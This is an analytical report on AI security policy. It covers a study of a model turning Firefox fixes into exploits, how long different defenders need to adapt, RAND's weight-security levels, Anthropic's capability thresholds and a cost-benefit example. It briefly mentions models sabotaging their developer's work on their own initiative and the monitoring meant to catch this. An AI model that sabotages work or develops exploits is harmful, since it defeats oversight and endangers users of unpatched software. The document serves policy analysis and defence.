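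*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, Mozilla had published security fixes that it had not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for all six, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. None of the companies providing the model intervened.

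The $1,000 does not include preparation. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for running the attacks. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers spent a similar amount. Mozilla has also fixed another weakness that the most recent attacks relied on, which should make them harder to repeat. But a criminal group could pay for the preparation once and use it many times, and Ament and colleagues expect better open models to make the problem worse.

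Their result means that users must update faster to stay safe. The older RAND finding was that a working exploit took a median of 22 days to develop. At that speed, a user who received each fix within a week was safe from attackers who started work when the fix appeared. If an exploit takes two days, the same user is exposed for five days. For an organisation that takes 90 days to install a fix, exposure rises from 68 days to 88. Weekly updates no longer prevent exposure entirely, but they still make it nearly 18 times shorter than a 90-day delay does.

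Finding more flaws can therefore hurt people who update slowly, because every fix that Glasswing produces protects those who install it but may draw attention to those who don't. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already send out updates every week. Changes like these may be a better use of a buffer than any single repair, because they also protect people against flaws that later models find.

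### For whom are five months enough?

If an open model matches a restricted one after five months, some defenders will be ready and others will have barely started. The answers in the table are rough judgements based on who has to act and what they have to do.

| Defence | What has to happen | Are five months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a browser that updates itself | One company writes and sends out the fix | Yes, for most known flaws |
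| Fixing widely used open-source software | Volunteers write the fix, and every product that uses the software adopts it | For the worst flaws, if the volunteers get help |
| Securing a hospital or power grid | Staff test changes on systems that people depend on, and replace some equipment | For better logins, backups and emergency drills, but rarely for new equipment |
| Stockpiling masks and screening DNA orders | Governments find the money and make the rules | Only if the plans already exist |
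| Developing new vaccines and drugs | Researchers invent, test and manufacture them | No |

Software changes fastest when one company controls both the code and the updates. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in one version of Firefox because it did not have to persuade anyone else to act. A flaw in an open-source component may be present in thousands of other products, and each supplier has to notice the fix, adopt it and pass it on.

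Hospitals and power companies often cannot install a fix on the day it arrives. Axios reported that staff may need to test it first in case it crashes a system, and that many fixes require switching the system off for a while. In an intensive care unit, that can be dangerous. In five months, these organisations can do more to strengthen protections that do not depend on any one fix. For example, a hospital that can treat patients without its network is safer from later flaws as well as this one. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second check at login and thorough records of activity. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting a power grid.

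**Biological defences** take longer still. Regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and companies then had to make and distribute billions of doses. Toner suggests preparing defences that do not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and drugs that work against many viruses. A government can buy masks within months if it has the money and factories can make enough of them, but new drugs may take many years to develop.

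Sectors that adapt slowly benefit most from forecasts. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment, and an open model matches each new capability five months after it first appears. If the group starts when a capability first appears, it will be exposed for 13 months. Restricting the capability for two more months would reduce this to 11 months. If a forecast led the group to start a year earlier, the exposure would fall from 13 months to one.

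Such forecasts are possible. In 2024, two years before Mythos Preview, Bernardi and colleagues cited two US government research agencies that were funding work to protect infrastructure because they expected AI to get good at finding software flaws. In biology, Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Governments that waited for proof of the danger from an open model would have wasted the most useful part of the warning.

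If a defence needs ten years of research, five months is only about 4% of that time, so neither a short restriction nor a good forecast is likely to be enough. In such cases Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument for lasting controls, but those controls do not all have to be on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the screening of DNA orders as a model for AI safeguards, and Toner lists it among the ways to use a buffer. Screening makes a dangerous sequence harder to obtain even for someone who has already downloaded the model, and a government can require it before any such model exists.

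## How much security does a given capability justify?

A company that restricts a model has to decide whom it is trying to keep out. Ordinary good security practice will stop most hobbyists from stealing the weights. Stopping a foreign intelligence service may take shielded buildings, chips with security features that current ones lack, and years of preparation. It would also slow the company's research. Few capabilities justify all of these measures, but some may.

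### What RAND's levels mean

AI companies and security specialists mostly discuss this choice using the terms in RAND (2024). Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to five classes of attacker, from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can, so a system that holds off criminal gangs should also hold off hobbyists.

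To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. The experts rated how feasible each of the 38 kinds of attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only the most common protections. The researchers then assigned each defence against a particular attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks are probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a developer needs defences against those eight only at SL4 or SL5.

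A security level is only "likely" to thwart its class of attacker, and RAND's ratings describe a single operation, so a system that would usually stop one gang may still fail if many gangs try. The claim is weaker for the top level, SL5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

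RAND's experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about state attackers, spies, break-ins and tampering with suppliers' products. Most agreed that nobody really understood attacks specific to AI. So the scale is least certain at the top, where a mistake would do the most harm.

RAND thinks its ratings may well underestimate the threat. Many of the national security experts said that most of the top state attacks they know about never become public. Estimating security from the price of an attack can also mislead. If an exploit costs $500,000 to develop, a state that already owns it can reuse it for far less. The ratings also mostly assume a foreign thief. A company whose own government spies on domestic businesses would have a much harder time protecting its weights.

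### From good practice to sealed buildings

RAND's 2024 scale covers only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built on it with a matching scale for research methods, ISL1 to ISL5. A developer that wants to protect its methods must also protect its weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The two levels can differ. A company that thought attackers mainly wanted its weights might choose SL4 for them and ISL2 for its methods.

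| Level | For model weights | For research methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary good practice | Ordinary good practice, with little effect on daily work |
| 3 | Tools that let staff use a model without being able to copy it | Sorting information by sensitivity, watching for insider threats, dividing up the network, checking suppliers |
| 4 and 5 | Defences against attacks that only states are likely to manage | Isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

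Because the weights file is so large, a developer can protect it by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold it. A one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to copy out at one gigabit a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the security staff time to notice and cut the connection.

Guarding a file doesn't protect a method that an engineer could explain in a phone call. For such methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, so that fewer people know the whole method and fewer computers hold it. But researchers make progress partly by talking to one another, so strict compartments slow them down more than a guarded file does. At the top two security levels, a company may also need government help with vetting and buildings.

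No company has reached SL5 yet. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on security engineers from AI companies, data centres and government. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, from March 2026, concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare.

Under the draft, a company would train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Smaller sealed areas within that network would hold the weights and run only code the company had tested and approved. A physical limit on outgoing data would still work if every other defence failed, and any data too large to send within that limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. This restriction could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, as companies now do. The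 task force does not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can reliably find malicious material hidden in training data.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They argue that such a company earns more by using a model for its own research than by serving customers with it. This makes isolation more practical. RAND assumed in 2024 that a leading model had to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate it.

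### What Anthropic's thresholds require

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions of policies that match a model's safeguards to its capabilities. A capability threshold in such a policy is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. One concerns models that might sabotage the company's work on their own initiative and calls mainly for monitoring, while the other three involve theft.

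| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present safeguards, called ASL-3, or improve them | Stop individuals and small teams from misusing or stealing the model |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
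| Fully automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Research unusual ways to stop the best-resourced attackers, and monitor its own AI development closely | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on insiders, including the chief executive |

The two right-hand columns exclude different attackers. ASL-3 is not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The SL4 recommendations exclude only attackers bound by a credible safety agreement covering the whole industry. But Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

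Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although the company withheld Mythos Preview because of that capability. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls hacking the biggest reason for change in the company's latest assessment of its risks. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival, and a company can argue that hacking alone would not cause them. But the thresholds then leave out the capability that has led to the strictest limits on who may use a model.

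The SL4 recommendation for automated research also seems inconsistent with its stated aim. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even theft by teams with support from "top-tier states". On RAND's scale, SL4 should stop most state hackers, but stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state requires SL5. Thiergart and colleagues choose SL5 for this capability, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *The Checklist* chose it for any AI that speeds up AI research more than fivefold. SL4 might be enough if the most capable states had all joined a safety agreement and only weaker ones remained outside it, but no such agreement exists.

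### Partial protection in writing

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a company choosing to stop some attackers and not others. Anthropic introduced the safeguards in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included filters on the hosted model's answers and more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically.

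The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal gangs, terrorists, activists, corporate spies and states running untargeted attacks on many companies. The company did not claim "total assurance" and said its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

Anthropic left out states that specifically targeted it, because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. This argument is reasonable for a state's own use of the model, since a government able to steal it can also hire biologists. But it does not cover a state that loses the stolen copy to someone else or passes it to a terrorist group.

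The treatment of employees is more doubtful. In the same month, Anthropic widened the exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all "sophisticated insiders". Despite the name, Anthropic defines this group as anyone, however unskilled, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them.

Anthropic explained that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. Both points may be true, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Requiring a second person to approve access makes this harder, so the weights had some protection against these employees even though the security target did not cover them.

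At that time, Anthropic also promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for its existing protections, and much the same attackers remain out of scope.

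According to the blogger's review, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet stop state attackers with new methods or insiders with access to the weights. It expected this to get harder because companies keep adding data centres, some less secure than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Better safeguards on hosted models also increase the risk of theft, because someone who can no longer misuse or imitate a model through an ordinary account has more reason to steal it. A company that strengthens these safeguards may therefore need to spend more on protecting the weights.

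### Choosing a level

A developer should keep raising security as long as the harm prevented exceeds the cost. The cost includes delayed products and slower research as well as guards and equipment. The harm includes harm to outsiders, which a company would ignore if it applied the Gordon–Loeb formula only to its own losses.

The invented example below compares a model that helps novice hackers with one that can do AI research without human help. The first table shows each attacker's chance of stealing the weights within a year, if it tries, and the harm that would follow.

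| Attacker | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Harm from stolen hacking model | Harm from stolen research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| State, ordinary operation | 40% | 30% | 8% | 2% | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Another state, top-priority operation | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10% | Would not try | $20 billion |

Criminals do the most harm with the hacking model because they sell copies to thousands of novices. A state already has better hackers and would keep the model to itself. Criminals have too few chips to do much with the research model, but a state with plenty of chips could use it to develop much more dangerous systems. The second table adds up the expected harm and the yearly cost of security, including lost research.

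| Level | Cost of security | Hacking model: expected harm | Hacking model: harm plus cost | Research model: expected harm | Research model: harm plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | $20 million | $220 million | $240 million | $20.04 billion | $20.06 billion |
| SL3 | $70 million | $55 million | **$125 million** | $16.01 billion | $16.08 billion |
| SL4 | $400 million | $14 million | $414 million | $9.60 billion | $10.00 billion |
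| SL5 | $2 billion | $6 million | $2.01 billion | $2.40 billion | **$4.40 billion** |

For the hacking model, moving from SL2 to SL3 costs $50 million and prevents $165 million of harm. Moving on to SL4 would cost another $330 million and prevent only $41 million more, so SL3 is the best choice. For the research model, even the last step, from SL4 to SL5, is worthwhile because it costs $1.6 billion and prevents $7.2 billion of harm. If SL5 slowed research so much that the step cost more than $7.2 billion, the company should stop at SL4.

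If the company bore 2% of the harm from a stolen research model and counted only its own losses, SL3 would be its cheapest option, at about $390 million a year, compared with about $2 billion for SL5. At SL3, everyone else would face almost $16 billion of expected harm.

A developer that compares each level only with the next can also stop too early. Suppose that SL4 costs $2.5 billion more than SL3 and prevents $2 billion more harm, and that SL5 costs a further $1 billion and prevents a further $6 billion of harm. The developer would stop at SL3, although going straight to SL5 would cost $3.5 billion more and prevent $8 billion more harm. This can happen when only the highest level stops the most dangerous attacker.

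The two models also need different kinds of protection. Novices will mostly try to misuse the hacking model through ordinary accounts, and guarding the weights does nothing to stop them. For that model, filters and identity checks may prevent more harm than tighter security around the weights. For the research model, the company should protect its training methods as well as the weights, because a state with enough chips could use those methods to train its own model.

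If one model has both abilities, it needs SL5. The same file contains everything the model can do, so its most dangerous ability determines how secure the file must be. The company could still sell a separate, weaker model that only needed SL3.

### When somebody else has an equally good model

Preventing the theft of a model achieves little if an equally capable open model is available to download. In the example, SL3 prevents $165 million of harm over a full year. Assuming that harm would build up evenly, SL3 is worth its cost only if an equally capable open model takes at least 3.6 months to appear. AISI estimated four to seven months for hacking, so SL3 would be worth its cost, though only just at the lower end. If the open model were already out, SL2 would be enough.

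This argument is open to abuse, since every developer can point to the others' models and conclude that its own adds little risk. Anthropic accepts such arguments but attaches conditions. It says it will still report when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the assessment. The argument is still correct where a true substitute exists, and these conditions make it harder to use carelessly.

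A rival that keeps its model private but guards it badly causes a similar problem. Suppose two companies have equally good research models, and a state mounts a top-priority operation against each. The table uses the chances from the example and assumes the two attempts are independent.

| First company | Second company | Chance that the state gets a model within a year |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | SL3 | 75% |
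| SL5 | SL3 | 55% |
| SL5 | SL5 | 19% |

The first company's move to SL5 lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, and the second company's move lowers it by another 36. So security at one company is useful alone, but much more useful if others match it. If any state able to steal from one company at SL3 could also steal from the other, the attempts are not independent, and the first company's move may achieve almost nothing by itself.

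This supports Anthropic's view that developers should raise security together. Its policy now makes three promises that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay its work until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay its work until it matches their precautions. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its work. Anthropic has not promised to delay if it has several close rivals and some of them are careless. This is the most likely situation, given how quickly other developers have caught up.

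### Security that arrives too late

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, the capability will exist for a year or more before anyone can protect it properly. In the example, each year the research model spends at SL3 instead of SL5 leaves the world $11.7 billion worse off, after subtracting what the company saves on security.

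Anthropic has tried to find out how much faster it could tighten its security. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not given physical security the same attention. It aims to broadly improve its ordinary security by July 2027.

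A threshold that takes effect when a capability appears can work for a filter or an approval rule, which a company can introduce in weeks or months, but it takes effect too late for a building or a new kind of chip. If SL5 takes two years to build and a company starts on the day its model crosses the threshold, the model will be exposed for two years. If the company has already done the slow parts, as the task force recommends, the exposure falls to six months. A forecast made six months ahead could remove the exposure by letting the company start the remaining work early.

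A company that prepares early may pay for protection it never needs. Anthropic took that risk on a small scale when it introduced ASL-3 before knowing whether Claude Opus 4 required it. A shielded data centre costs far more, but if SL5 would save billions of dollars a year, even a modest chance of needing it justifies spending a lot in advance.

The company could also delay training until it can protect the model, which is close to what Barnett recommends for the most dangerous models. But waiting achieves little if a state can steal an equally good model from a less secure rival.

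### Who decides when a model has crossed the line?

So far, the companies mostly judge themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But he objects that a commitment is supposed to hold even when the company no longer likes it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

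The threshold for automated research shows why companies want to be able to revise their rules. Anthropic changed its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the idea had been hard to define. Under one version of the test, the threshold is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic decided that it should not count if progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That may be sensible, but Anthropic was changing a safety rule that it has to follow itself, about six months before the date when it thinks its models might plausibly reach the threshold.

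In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the reasoning with the help of unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be right, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can choose its own security level based on an inadequate argument.

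Anthropic has since agreed to embed independent evaluators in the company. Its policy requires a full outside review when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of its risk assessment leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. This review is the strongest check, but it begins only after Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, which is the decision that most needs outside scrutiny. The policy's yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

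Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a developer's security is adequate. The blogger's review notes that Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights in August but withheld caveats about six of them, without saying which six. Publishing those caveats would help thieves. The solution is to show the caveats to inspectors who can keep them secret. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

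RAND's levels give such inspectors something definite to test, because each is defined by the attacker it should withstand. To check a claim of SL3, a company or regulator could hire ten experienced professionals for several months, with a budget of $1 million, to try to reach the weights. A similar test of SL4 would take 100 people, a year and $10 million, which a large AI company could afford. A full test of SL5 would take 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Nobody is likely to pay for that, so a claim to have reached SL5 will rest on experts' judgement.
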